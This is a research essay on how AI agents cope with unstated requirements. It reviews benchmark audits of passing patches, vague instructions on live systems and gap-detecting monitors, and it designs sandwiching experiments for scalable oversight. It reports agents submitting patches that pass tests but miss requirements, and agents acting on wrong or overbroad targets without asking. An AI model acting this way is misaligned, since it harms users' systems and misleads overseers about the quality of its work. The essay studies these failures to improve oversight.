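*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tool for auditing AI-written patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests. One agent lists what the task asks for and writes new tests for anything a patch seems to miss. A new test counts only if the benchmark's own reference solution passes it, and a second agent discards tests of behavior that the task doesn't call for. Of 4,487 passing patches by six models, 1,545 (34%) failed the audit.

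Yao and colleagues call a requirement explicit if the auditing agent can quote a passage that states it, and they fail any patch that breaks an explicit requirement. They judge an implicit requirement by how many models skip it. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing patches for that task lack it. If more than half of the models skip it, Yao and colleagues call the requirement ambiguous, blame the task description and don't fail patches for lacking it. Otherwise they treat it as something a reader should have inferred.

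Suppose the task is to repair parse_date, and six models have each produced ten patches that pass the official tests. The reference solution returns the same result for an empty string as for any other unreadable date, and it logs the failure, though the request mentions neither behavior.

| Invented example | Patches without the usual result | Patches without the log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
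| Model B | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Model C | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Model D | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Model E | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Model F | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Models that skip it | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Verdict | Inferable, so 22 patches fail | Ambiguous, so none fail |

The rule counts models rather than patches because some models have many more attempts than others. If model E had produced 100 patches, 70 of them without the usual result, then 85 of the 150 patches would lack it. But still only two of the six models would skip it, so the verdict would stay the same.

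By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch, contain at least one ambiguous requirement. One task asks for a property that tells a program whether a scrolling log is following its newest entries, but the description doesn't define the property for a log whose automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution reports that such a log is not following, while all 30 audited patches report that it is. Both answers make sense, and Yao and colleagues note that one more sentence would have removed the ambiguity.

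### Where the vote goes wrong

Yao and colleagues admit that models may recognize a requirement and skip it anyway. The programs that run agents often include instructions to keep changes small, and training on tests doesn't reward behavior that the tests don't check. Different models may also misread a requirement in the same way. In either case, the rule classifies a clear requirement as ambiguous.

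A deeper problem is that the models being tested also set the standard. If nearly every model neglects a convention, this counts as a flaw in the task under the rule. In METR's 2025 study of an agent's patches, the agent wrote a new helper although the project already had a function for the job. If most models did the same, all of them would be excused, whatever the maintainers thought. The six models are also not independent, since three are versions of Claude Opus and two are versions of GPT. When all six have passing patches, a habit of the three Claude models becomes a majority habit if just one other model shares it.

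The rule can also be too strict, because the reference solution shows only how one author did the task. If most models have a habit and the reference solution happens to follow it, the rule makes the habit a requirement, even if other experts would not insist on it.

A cheaper version of the tool reuses the tests it wrote for one patch on every other patch for the same task. It rejected 1,863 patches, and the full audit rejected only 49% of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous tasks, which suggests that their method doesn't consistently determine what a task requires.

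Experts would make better readers than models in a study of novices. A requirement would then count as a convention if most experts met it without being told, as most economists in the DACA study did by adjusting their standard errors.

### Tests that ask for more than the task

Because Yao and colleagues audited only patches that had passed, they could not find good patches that had failed unfairly. After criticizing SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher then examined the flagged tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew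 its recommendation.

Some of these tasks had tests that were too weak, and some had misleading descriptions. In the others, the tests checked requirements that the description did not state. They either accepted only one way of writing the code or checked for something that the description left out and that was "not reasonably inferable". Contributors wrote the tests for real pull requests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees.

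OpenAI gave its investigating agents the whole repository so that they could tell real omissions from gaps that nearby code and the project's conventions would fill. By this standard, leaving out a requirement is a real omission only if the information needed to meet it can't be found, regardless of how many models meet it. If parse_date returns an empty value for every other unreadable date, a patch should do the same for an empty string, even if five models in six raise an error. If a hidden test requires an error message whose wording appears nowhere in the project, the task's author has left out necessary information.

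Someone still has to judge which unstated requirements are reasonable. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agents did, and the two groups' categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers had seen the reference solution, which makes it hard to judge what a reader could have inferred without it.

### Requests to a simulated phone

In a February 2026 study, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used 205 requests to an agent that controls an iPhone. Two reviewers checked that the agent could discover each hidden requirement and that the requirement was not just its author's own idea.

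In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. In stereo, each of them would hear only one channel, so the agent has to switch the sound to mono. It also has to notice that the sound is much louder on the right, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio setting changes. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, and GPT-5.2 checks the result against at least three criteria.

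An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5% and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.1, 27.3%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of the criteria in a scenario.

These figures do not measure how often agents fail at everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used one model to make draft scenarios harder until another failed them, and they kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents could not ask the user questions. All the models date from 2025. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%, so scores did not rise steadily with each version.

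Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 attempts that met some but not all criteria, in scenarios where the agent could have found the missing information. Agents often acted without looking around first. They turned on a feature but not the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. The agents presumably knew what mono sound is for, so a list of conventions would have helped them mainly as a reminder to look around first.

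### Vague instructions on live systems

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on jobs such as deleting old code branches, undoing a release and silencing alerts. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks with 32 versions of the instruction for each, or 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how exactly they name its target (four levels) and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so only the wording can explain a change in behavior.

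| Agent program and model (% of all runs) | Right action, nothing more | Wrong target or too broad | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

The abstract gives a much higher range for harmful actions, 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range excludes runs in which the agent did nothing.

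The wording of the target mattered most. When the instruction named it exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several things, 8.6% were right. Knowing the conventions doesn't help a reader work out which old branch the user means, so this part of the benchmark mostly measures how agents handle missing information, and a good response is to ask the user. Claude Haiku often asked. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever did, and it had both the most correct actions and the most harmful ones.

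One likely convention in the benchmark is that engineers take more care on a system that other people depend on. The agents showed little sign of following it, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. But Ji and colleagues did not give the tasks to engineers, so it is unknown how much more careful people would have been. The researchers also turned off the confirmation steps that normally let a person stop an agent, and two of the three models are small and cheap.

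### Noticing what a document leaves out

SpecGAP tests whether a model can notice a missing requirement, which it would need to do before asking about one. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) released it in October as part of the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They deleted 484 requirements from 100 detailed task documents, four or five from most. A monitoring model then read each shortened document along with the finished code and reported choices in the code that the document didn't specify. For example, a deleted requirement might be how to score unanswered questions on a test, which can change which of two models scores higher.

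The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of deletions a monitor found with the share of its reports that were correct. Kimi K3 did best, with 0.494, followed by GLM-5.3 (0.481) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.456). Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.328 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.123. A method that arranges the code into a map of behaviors and evidence raised Kimi K3's score to 0.558. All eight monitors ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so they could probably do better.

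The scoring may also be harsh, because a report counts as wrong if it matches none of the deleted requirements. A real document may leave other choices open, and a monitor that reported one of them would lose points.

Models usually proposed good questions about the gaps they found. Kimi K3's questions about the gaps it found scored 0.927 out of 1. Noticing the gaps was harder, as it was for the newcomer to parse_date. SpecGAP provides little evidence about conventions, however, because Sun and colleagues avoided deleting generic knowledge. They chose requirements whose removal left several plausible choices open, so a reader can't supply them from habit.

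### Writing more of it down

The other remedy is to say more in the request. In November, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) reported an experiment in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* with 72 people who had taken a course on writing software requirements. Each had to write a Python function with help from ChatGPT-4o, by then an old model. For half of them, the function had to suggest meeting times, and for the rest it had to check whether there were enough resources to meet a set of requests.

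One group started prompting straight away. A second first filled in a short form covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. The third had a longer form, which also asked for edge cases, forbidden behavior, properties that must always hold, and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. The groups' programs failed an average of 21.5, 19.7 and 11.4 of 33 hidden tests, respectively.

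The long form resembles a convention sheet for people who write requirements, since it tells them what to cover and contains nothing about meetings or resources. It cut failures by almost half, while the short form barely helped. But its headings closely match Onagh and Nayebi's categories of hidden tests, so it may have hinted at what the tests would check. The differences between the groups were highly significant in a simple comparison, but in a model that adjusts for the task, the long form's advantage over no form was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

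The participants also predicted how well their programs would do. Those without a form overestimated by about 23 percentage points. Onagh and Nayebi credit the long form with better calibration, but the group that used it underestimated by 22 points, an error about as large. The group with the short form came closest at first, overestimating by 6 points.

More detail does not always help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) deleted one requirement at a time from programming problems and gave ten models the original and shortened versions. On HumanEval, whose problems are a sentence or two long, the deletion fixed an average of 4.7 wrong answers per model and broke 24 correct ones. On LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 long problems from programming competitions, it fixed an average of 29.4 and broke 38.7, a net loss of less than one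 percentage point.

One of the problems was to find the shortest trip through a set of cities, and its description included the limit that no road was longer than a billion units. A model used a shortcut that works only on some maps when the description included this limit, and the correct general method when it didn't. Akli and colleagues think the limit led the model to recall a familiar but wrong solution, but they base this on their reading of individual cases and did not test it.

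The long problems also contain repeated information, so a deleted rule can often still be inferred from the examples or the input format. The small loss on LiveCodeBench therefore doesn't show that models can do without requirements. On HumanEval, where the remaining text had little to replace what was deleted, even Claude Sonnet 4 lost almost 10 points.

### When the model knows more of the conventions than its supervisor

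In a sandwiching experiment, a non-expert supervises a model that may know the field's conventions better than they do. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an agent writing requirements for a university website added backups and encryption that its user had not asked for. A non-expert who asked a good agent to repair parse_date might receive a short patch with a proper test and never learn that the patch needed to be short or to include a test.

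If the model already supplies most of what is on a convention sheet, giving the sheet to novices will hardly change their scores, and the reading component will look small even if they misread the task badly. The novices' success may also look like the result of good supervision when the model would have done the same unsupervised. How often this happens is unclear, because none of the three benchmarks had people attempt the same tasks. An ordinary phone owner might well do better than 48.3% on the iPhone scenarios, while few people who can't code would think to check whether outside programs use a function's old name.

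A non-expert can also remove what the model got right. To someone who has never maintained code, a test looks like extra lines, and an agent that follows instructions will delete it on request. Onagh and Nayebi's participants all had training in requirements, yet they were overconfident when they didn't write requirements down. Non-experts without that training could easily be worse at judging what a finished program lacks.

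An agent that asks questions can teach its supervisor some of the conventions. A novice who is asked "Should the function still accept the old argument name?" may learn that the name matters. But the novice can't tell whether the question reflects what maintainers care about or only a habit of the agent, and won't learn that a test is also expected if the agent asks only about the argument.

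## An experiment to separate reading the task differently from missing knowledge

Experts usually have knowledge of conventions, knowledge of the topic and skill together, so their lead over novices doesn't show how much each contributes. Researchers could teach some novices only the conventions, others only the topic and others both, then measure how much of the gap closes in each group. Nobody seems to have run this proposed design as a whole, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

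### Novices in the maintainer's role

Each participant would read an issue from an open-source project and a patch that an AI model wrote for it, then decide whether the project should accept the patch. The score would be how often the participant agrees with the project's maintainers. This is a simple form of sandwiching, because the novices would supervise a model that writes better code than they do. Anyone who can reliably tell good patches from bad ones could use those judgments to correct or train the model.

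The maintainers would review patches without knowing who wrote them, as they did in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Using past decisions from the projects' records would be easier, but some of those decisions have little to do with quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that some maintainers refuse AI-written code on principle, and that others give no reason except that a change looks AI-made. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests in that study without comment or review. Novices scored against such decisions would earn points for recognizing an AI model's style.

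Unlike METR's reviewers, the maintainers in this experiment should also apply their usual standards on tests, because the rule about tests is one of the conventions under study.

If participants could only accept or reject a patch, novices who understood nothing could score about 50 out of 100 by guessing. A better answer sheet has four options: accept, reject because the patch doesn't solve the problem, reject because it breaks other code, and reject for poor code quality. The three reasons for rejection are the main ones METR's maintainers used. With equal numbers of each kind of patch, guessing scores 25. Asking for a reason also shows whether novices who reject a flawed patch know what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), AI models judged solutions to hard science questions. GPT-4o was about as good as two other leading models at telling flawed solutions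 from correct ones, but much worse at saying what the flaw was.

The novices must be able to read a short patch. Feitelson recommends classifying participants by ability rather than student status, so a short test should decide who takes part. Suitable people might have finished two or three programming courses without contributing to a shared project. Ability also affects who benefits from extra material. In one experiment Feitelson reviews, annotations on software diagrams helped inexperienced students catch up with more experienced ones. In another, a different type of diagram helped only the experienced participants, which widened the gap.

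### Four groups and their scores

Researchers would randomly assign the novices to receive a convention sheet, a topic tutorial, both, or neither. For the parse_date library, the sheet might include "a bug fix comes with a test that fails on the old code" and "don't rename arguments that outside programs use". The tutorial might explain how the language reports errors and how computers store dates and time zones.

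Cho and colleagues' experiment with novice tutors came closest to this design, but their guidance mixed conventions with teaching techniques. Here, maintainers would sort every line and keep on the sheet only those a novice could follow from the words alone, without first learning how the code works. The sheet should also draw on what maintainers do in real reviews, because experts leave things out when they write guidance from memory.

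The scores below are invented. The experts are maintainers who had no part in deciding which answers are right.

| Group | Average score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Novices, no materials | 50 |
| Novices, topic tutorial | 58 |
| Novices, convention sheet | 62 |
| Novices, both | 74 |
| Experts, no materials | 80 |

The gap is 30 points, and the two documents together close 24 of them. How much of that belongs to conventions depends on the order of the calculation:

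| Order of the calculation | Conventions | Topic knowledge | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions first | 62 − 50 = 12 | 74 − 62 = 12 | 6 |
| Topic knowledge first | 74 − 58 = 16 | 58 − 50 = 8 | 6 |
| Average of both orders | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Separately, the sheet adds 12 points and the tutorial adds 8, for a total of 20, but together they add 24. The extra 4 points are the interaction (74 − 62 − 58 + 50), and each calculation counts them toward whichever document it adds last. A plausible reason for the interaction is that a novice who knows that a fix needs a test that fails on the old code still has to work out whether a particular test would fail, and the tutorial helps with that.

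Economists face the same problem when they divide a change in inequality between two causes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the two orders agree only if the interaction is zero and can otherwise give quite different results. Neither order is more correct, because the order is part of the arithmetic and doesn't reflect what the novices read first. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) describes the popular solution of averaging over every possible order. With two causes, this average equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

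*Do covariates explain why these groups differ* (2026) warns that averaging the two orders destroys information when their effects have opposite signs. Suppose the sheet raised untutored novices' scores by 20 points but lowered tutored novices' scores by 6, perhaps because they began rejecting good patches over minor flaws. The average would be a gain of 7, which describes neither group. Researchers should therefore report both orders. In the invented results the effects are 12 and 16, so conventions account for 40% to 53% of the gap, and the average of 14 is a fair summary. The 12 is the reading component in the strict sense.

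The remaining 6 points could be practiced skill or anything the two documents left out. They are also the least certain figure in the table. The ten experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the 95% interval around their average extends about 7 points either way, which is more than the remainder.

The interaction is hard to estimate too. If novices' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 25 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 4-point interaction would take about 440 per group. Even if detected, the interaction might mean little. According to *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable. An interaction in scores could appear even if the sheet and the tutorial each add a fixed amount of understanding, because the test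 may turn understanding into points unevenly. For instance, if many patches are of medium difficulty and few are easy, the same gain in understanding earns more points in the middle of the scale than near the bottom.

### Where the right answers come from

At least three maintainers should judge each patch separately, and only patches on which they agree should count. Recchia and colleagues took a similar approach in one part of FindTheFlaws, which consists of five collections of problems with correct and flawed solutions. At least two experts reviewed every sentence of AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Recchia and colleagues classed a sentence as ambiguous if only one expert objected to it, and they left these 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) out of their evaluations.

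FindTheFlaws could also supply tasks for the experiment. Its medical collection has 319 exam questions, each with a long answer from a version of GPT-4. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 questions as unreliable because neither of the two clinicians who reviewed them chose the official answer. This may be because most of the clinicians had trained for practice in the UK, whereas the questions assume American standards. If so, the doctors had a different default from the exam's writers, and grading by the answer key alone would have counted British practice as ignorance. Similarly, one Lojban expert rejected both possible answers to 18 questions because of a rule that the language's speakers disagree about.

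The programming collection can serve as a control. It has 648 competition problems, each with a working solution or one containing a subtle bug. Test cases determine whether a solution works, and nobody has to maintain it, so the conventions of shared code hardly matter. A convention sheet should therefore not help novices with these problems, and if it does, something other than conventions is raising their scores.

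Patches can be sorted similarly. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) assembled 90 patches for the web framework Django, 60 of which passed a benchmark's own tests but failed stronger ones. Those 60 don't work properly, so a topic tutorial should help novices with them more than a convention sheet would. The sheet should help most with patches that work but break a requirement reviewers care about. *SWE-Gate* tests for such requirements separately from whether the code works. If the sheet raised scores equally on both kinds of patch, the gains probably wouldn't come from teaching conventions.

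Even careful labels need rechecking. After collecting the data for the Django study, the researchers and several AI agents rechecked every label against seven written rules. They changed three labels from "correct" to "wrong" because each patch failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test had used.

A harder problem is that the maintainers may all agree and still be too strict. Suppose the request doesn't mention empty strings and nothing in the project shows how to treat them. Three maintainers happen to prefer an empty result, and a novice accepts a patch that raises an error. Scoring this as a mistake inflates the expert–novice gap and makes a reasonable choice look like a lack of expertise.

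*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that can find such cases. AI models from two families check each task's tests and try to name a reasonable alternative patch that the tests would reject. After the researchers repaired the faulty tasks, the model they used to measure difficulty passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight on 154 repaired tasks, while its results changed by 0.0 on 92 tasks they had left alone. Faults in the 154 tasks had therefore caused about a quarter of the model's attempts to fail, and a benchmark would have counted these as failures of ability.

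Before the experiment, maintainers could ask of each patch they rejected whether a competent contributor who had studied the project could have submitted it in good faith. If so, both verdicts should earn the point. Participants would also write a sentence defending each decision, and the maintainers would read a sample of these without knowing whether a novice or an expert had written them. This would shrink the measured gap only by removing differences unrelated to expertise.

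### A vague request and a full one

A second experiment changes the request instead of the reader's preparation. Half of the experts and half of the novices get a vague instruction, such as "Decide whether the project should accept this patch". The others get a full one, which states everything the maintainers expect of a fix for that issue. The measure is how much the expert–novice gap shrinks:

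D = (E_vague − N_vague) − (E_full − N_full)

E and N are the average scores of the experts and novices under each instruction. Suppose that experts score 80 with the vague instruction and 85 with the full one, while novices score 50 and 68 (again invented). The gap falls from 30 points to 17, so D is 13. If experts fill in the unstated expectations from habit, the full instruction should help them less than it helps novices, and D should be positive. A choice that no convention settles should lower both groups' scores by about the same amount under the vague instruction, so its effect on D largely cancels out.

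Researchers have run versions of this comparison on AI agents, including the one by Ji and colleagues, but without expert and novice groups. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared fully specified tasks with versions whose goals, constraints or context were ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals reduced completion the most and unclear constraints the least, but the ranking changed when the benchmark also considered whether finished work met the requirements. Many conventions are constraints, so a person who misses one will usually finish the job but deliver something unacceptable. A study of conventions therefore has to score whether the result is acceptable, as the maintainers' verdicts do.

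D can be positive for reasons unrelated to conventions. Suppose the full instruction halves everyone's mistakes, so that experts go from 20 mistakes in 100 to 10 and novices go from 50 to 25. Because the experts had fewer mistakes to begin with, the gap falls from 30 points to 15 and D is 15, even though the instruction helped both groups in the same proportion.

Interactions in general have this weakness. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate a point that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978: an interaction whose lines don't cross on a graph may vanish when researchers measure the same results on a different scale. Rohrer and Arslan note that the problem also affects yes-or-no outcomes and measures with a floor or ceiling, and the patch scores have both features. Researchers can partly guard against this by also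 reporting the share of mistakes each group avoids. In the invented results, the full instruction removes 25% of the experts' mistakes and 36% of the novices', so it still helps novices more, but the difference is less dramatic than a D of 13 suggests.

The ceiling may also be well below 100. METR's figure for human patches, for example, was 68%. If a second panel of maintainers would agree with the first on only 82% of the patches, experts who score 80 have almost no room to improve, and D mostly measures the novices' improvement. The researchers should recruit that second panel, treat its agreement rate as the ceiling, and choose patches hard enough that experts given the vague instruction score well below it.

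The full instruction can also give away answers. If it states that an empty string must give the same result as any other unreadable date, and the patch contains the comment "raise an error on empty strings", a participant can reject the patch by comparing the two sentences. The instruction also gives a hint if it mentions argument names only when the patch has renamed one. Whoever writes the full instructions should therefore do so before seeing any patches, and cover the same headings for every issue.

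A group of people who can't program would show whether this worked. If they score nearly as well as the novices with the full instruction, the instruction's wording explains the novices' scores. Finding out whether the instruction is still incomplete requires a different check. In part of the audit of training tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the repaired tasks without seeing the tests, and the researchers removed two tasks because an attempt still failed a test that the audit had flagged.

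### Writing down what "done" means

Neither experiment measures how participants interpret the request. Before showing anyone a patch, the researchers could ask each participant to list what a fix for this issue must do before the project should accept it. Each list would look like one of the two that the newcomer and the experienced contributor wrote for parse_date. The researchers would then count how many of the maintainers' agreed items each list includes.

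Some experts already work this way. *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (2026) compared teachers and experts building teaching software by describing it to an AI system. Three of the experts defined success criteria for each stage while they were still framing the problem, then checked the software against those criteria as they built it. It was mostly the experts who had the skill of supervising the work while it was under way.

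The lists would help explain the scores. If novices with the sheet name more of the maintainers' items and also judge patches better, the sheet has probably changed how they read the task. If their judgments improve but their lists don't, it has probably worked some other way.

Experts may write short lists because it doesn't occur to them to state the obvious items. After the last patch, everyone should also see a set of possible requirements, some of them false, and mark the ones that apply. Writing a list may also improve people's judgment by making them think about requirements they would have skipped. Only half of each group should write a list, so that the researchers can measure this effect.

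### Issues that reverse the convention

Perhaps one in ten issues should call for something that usually counts as a mistake. For example, an issue might ask for the removal of an old argument that the project has announced it will drop in its next version. The correct patch deliberately breaks outside programs, so a maintainer judging from habit might reject it, just as advanced students filled in the usual line of an odd program.

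These issues would also distinguish learning a convention from paying more attention. A participant who has just read "don't rename or remove arguments that outside programs use" may reject the patch without looking further. The sheet would then raise novices' scores on ordinary issues and lower them on the reversed ones. Greater attention should raise scores on both kinds of issue, since an attentive reader would notice the announcement. A reversal is also stronger evidence than most interactions, because no change of scale can turn a loss into a gain.

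The project's documents must state the exception where a careful reader would find it, or the test would be unfair to everyone. Too many such issues would make participants expect tricks.

### Experts from a neighboring field

A third group, between the experts and the novices, would help show which conventions matter. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson asked participants to design experiments on a question about memory. Four were psychologists who studied memory, six were psychologists in other areas with similar publication records, and 30 were undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists share many general skills in experimentation, and that bright undergraduates lack many of them.

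They also summarize two earlier studies of the same type. In one, Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people how they would raise crop production as head of the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture. Political scientists spent a lot of time working out what the problem was, even if they had never specialized in the Soviet Union. Chemists and undergraduates spent little time on it, so scientific training was not enough. However, the chemists may have had the skill of working out what a problem is, but lacked the knowledge to use it here.

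In the other study, Schraagen asked participants to design an experiment to find out what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other specialties were as systematic as the specialists in the senses, but their designs, though logical, were often unlikely to work in practice. The students were less systematic. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the students may have mistaken the task for an engineering problem, where the aim is a practical result rather than an explanation. If that is right, part of the gap between the students and the psychologists came from how the students read the task, but Schraagen's study could not have confirmed this.

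For the patch experiment, the middle group could be experienced programmers who maintain other projects. They know the disciplinary defaults and the genre norms of bug fixes but not this project's codebase conventions. Suppose they score 72, compared with 80 for this project's maintainers and 50 for novices. Giving them only the project-specific lines of the sheet would show how much of the 8-point difference comes from codebase conventions. Comparing the middle group with the novices gives weaker evidence, because programmers with ten years' experience differ from students in many other ways.

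### A sheet with nothing useful on it

People may take more care just because they received a page of instructions. To measure this effect, another group should get a placebo sheet, equally long and concrete, with true conventions that don't help with the task, such as the project's rules for writing release announcements. If novices score 50 with no sheet, 54 with the placebo and 62 with the real sheet, the conventions account for 8 of the 12 points gained. Any general advice, such as "read the whole patch before deciding", should appear on both sheets or on neither.

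The placebo has precedents, including the essay-writing tips that Cho and colleagues gave to a language model. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) simulated people who supervise coding agents and read their reports. Some supervisors learned a fact that the report had left out, and others got a matched reminder of a fact they already knew. The omitted fact changed the supervisor's next instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than the reminder did (95% interval 10.2 to 28.0), though the changed instructions didn't necessarily improve the work.

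Reading time also needs to be controlled, because novices who get both documents spend longer preparing than any other group. The simplest solution is to have every group read two documents, with a placebo replacing the sheet or tutorial if the group isn't assigned it. All the groups could then take the same attention checks, which wasn't possible in Cho and colleagues' study.

### Why the sheet is a diagnostic arm

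The tutorial, the full instruction and the convention sheet all break Bowman and colleagues' rule against expert input. The sheet would break it even if a language model wrote it from maintainers' reviews, because the content would still come from experts.

The groups with these materials show why unaided novices fail, but researchers should not present them as ways of supervising AI. Sandwiching is practice for tasks at which no human is an expert, and nobody could write a convention sheet for those tasks. A company that wants its staff to review AI-written code can still give them a convention sheet, and probably should.

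### What each result would mean for an oversight method

To test an oversight method, such as a debate between two models or a chat with an AI assistant, researchers would add two groups of novices. One would use the method alone, and the other would use it with the sheet. The four original groups should work without an assistant, because a capable model could hide the effect of the sheet.

In these invented results, novices score 50 with nothing and 62 with the sheet alone.

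| Method alone | Method and sheet | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 63 | The method mainly conveyed the conventions |
| 62 | 74 | The method supplied something that the sheet lacks |
| 74 | 75 | The method supplied the conventions and more |
| 52 | 74 | The method works only for people who know what to look for |

In the first row, a researcher could correctly report that the method closed 40% of the gap, but a single page closed just as much. The method still deserves some credit, because it got the conventions out of an untrusted model without expert help. But it might not carry over to a new kind of task that has no conventions for the model to pass on. The result also gives no reason to think that novices could now catch a patch that follows every convention but doesn't work.

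The distinction matters for interpreting Zhou and colleagues' results with their question tree. Claude Opus 4.5 built websites from requirements documents produced with the tree, and a model judged that the sites met 66% of the target requirements, compared with 34% for sites built from documents written without any conversation. Adding a group that had a free-form chat and a list of the tree's five headings would show how much of the improvement came from the headings and how much from the easier questions.

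Supporters of an oversight method should hope for the results in the second or third row. In the second, the method and the sheet each add 12 points and together add 24, so they seem to contribute different things. In the third, the sheet adds almost nothing beyond what the method already provides. Either result would be good evidence that novices gained topic knowledge or skill from the model. The improvement should also appear on the patches that don't work, which would provide a further test.

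If the sheet makes no difference, the other measurements can help explain why. Novices who had read the task correctly from the start would already list the maintainers' requirements. Those who ignored the sheet would rarely mention anything on it when they rejected a patch. If neither pattern appears, they probably lacked skill, which is how Khatri explains the results with instruction files.

Khatri warns that an experiment can detect an effect only on tasks that participants sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and these tasks differed between the two agents in that study. Experimenters should therefore choose the patches using a pilot with real novices, because a set that suits experts could leave novices guessing on nearly all of them.

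The result in the fourth row would affect how to interpret earlier failures. A method that adds 2 points alone and 12 with the convention sheet would look useless in an ordinary sandwiching experiment, because participants would have a capable assistant but not know which questions to ask it. Researchers who have found no benefit from an oversight method on open-ended work could repeat the study, giving half of the participants a convention sheet, before abandoning the method.
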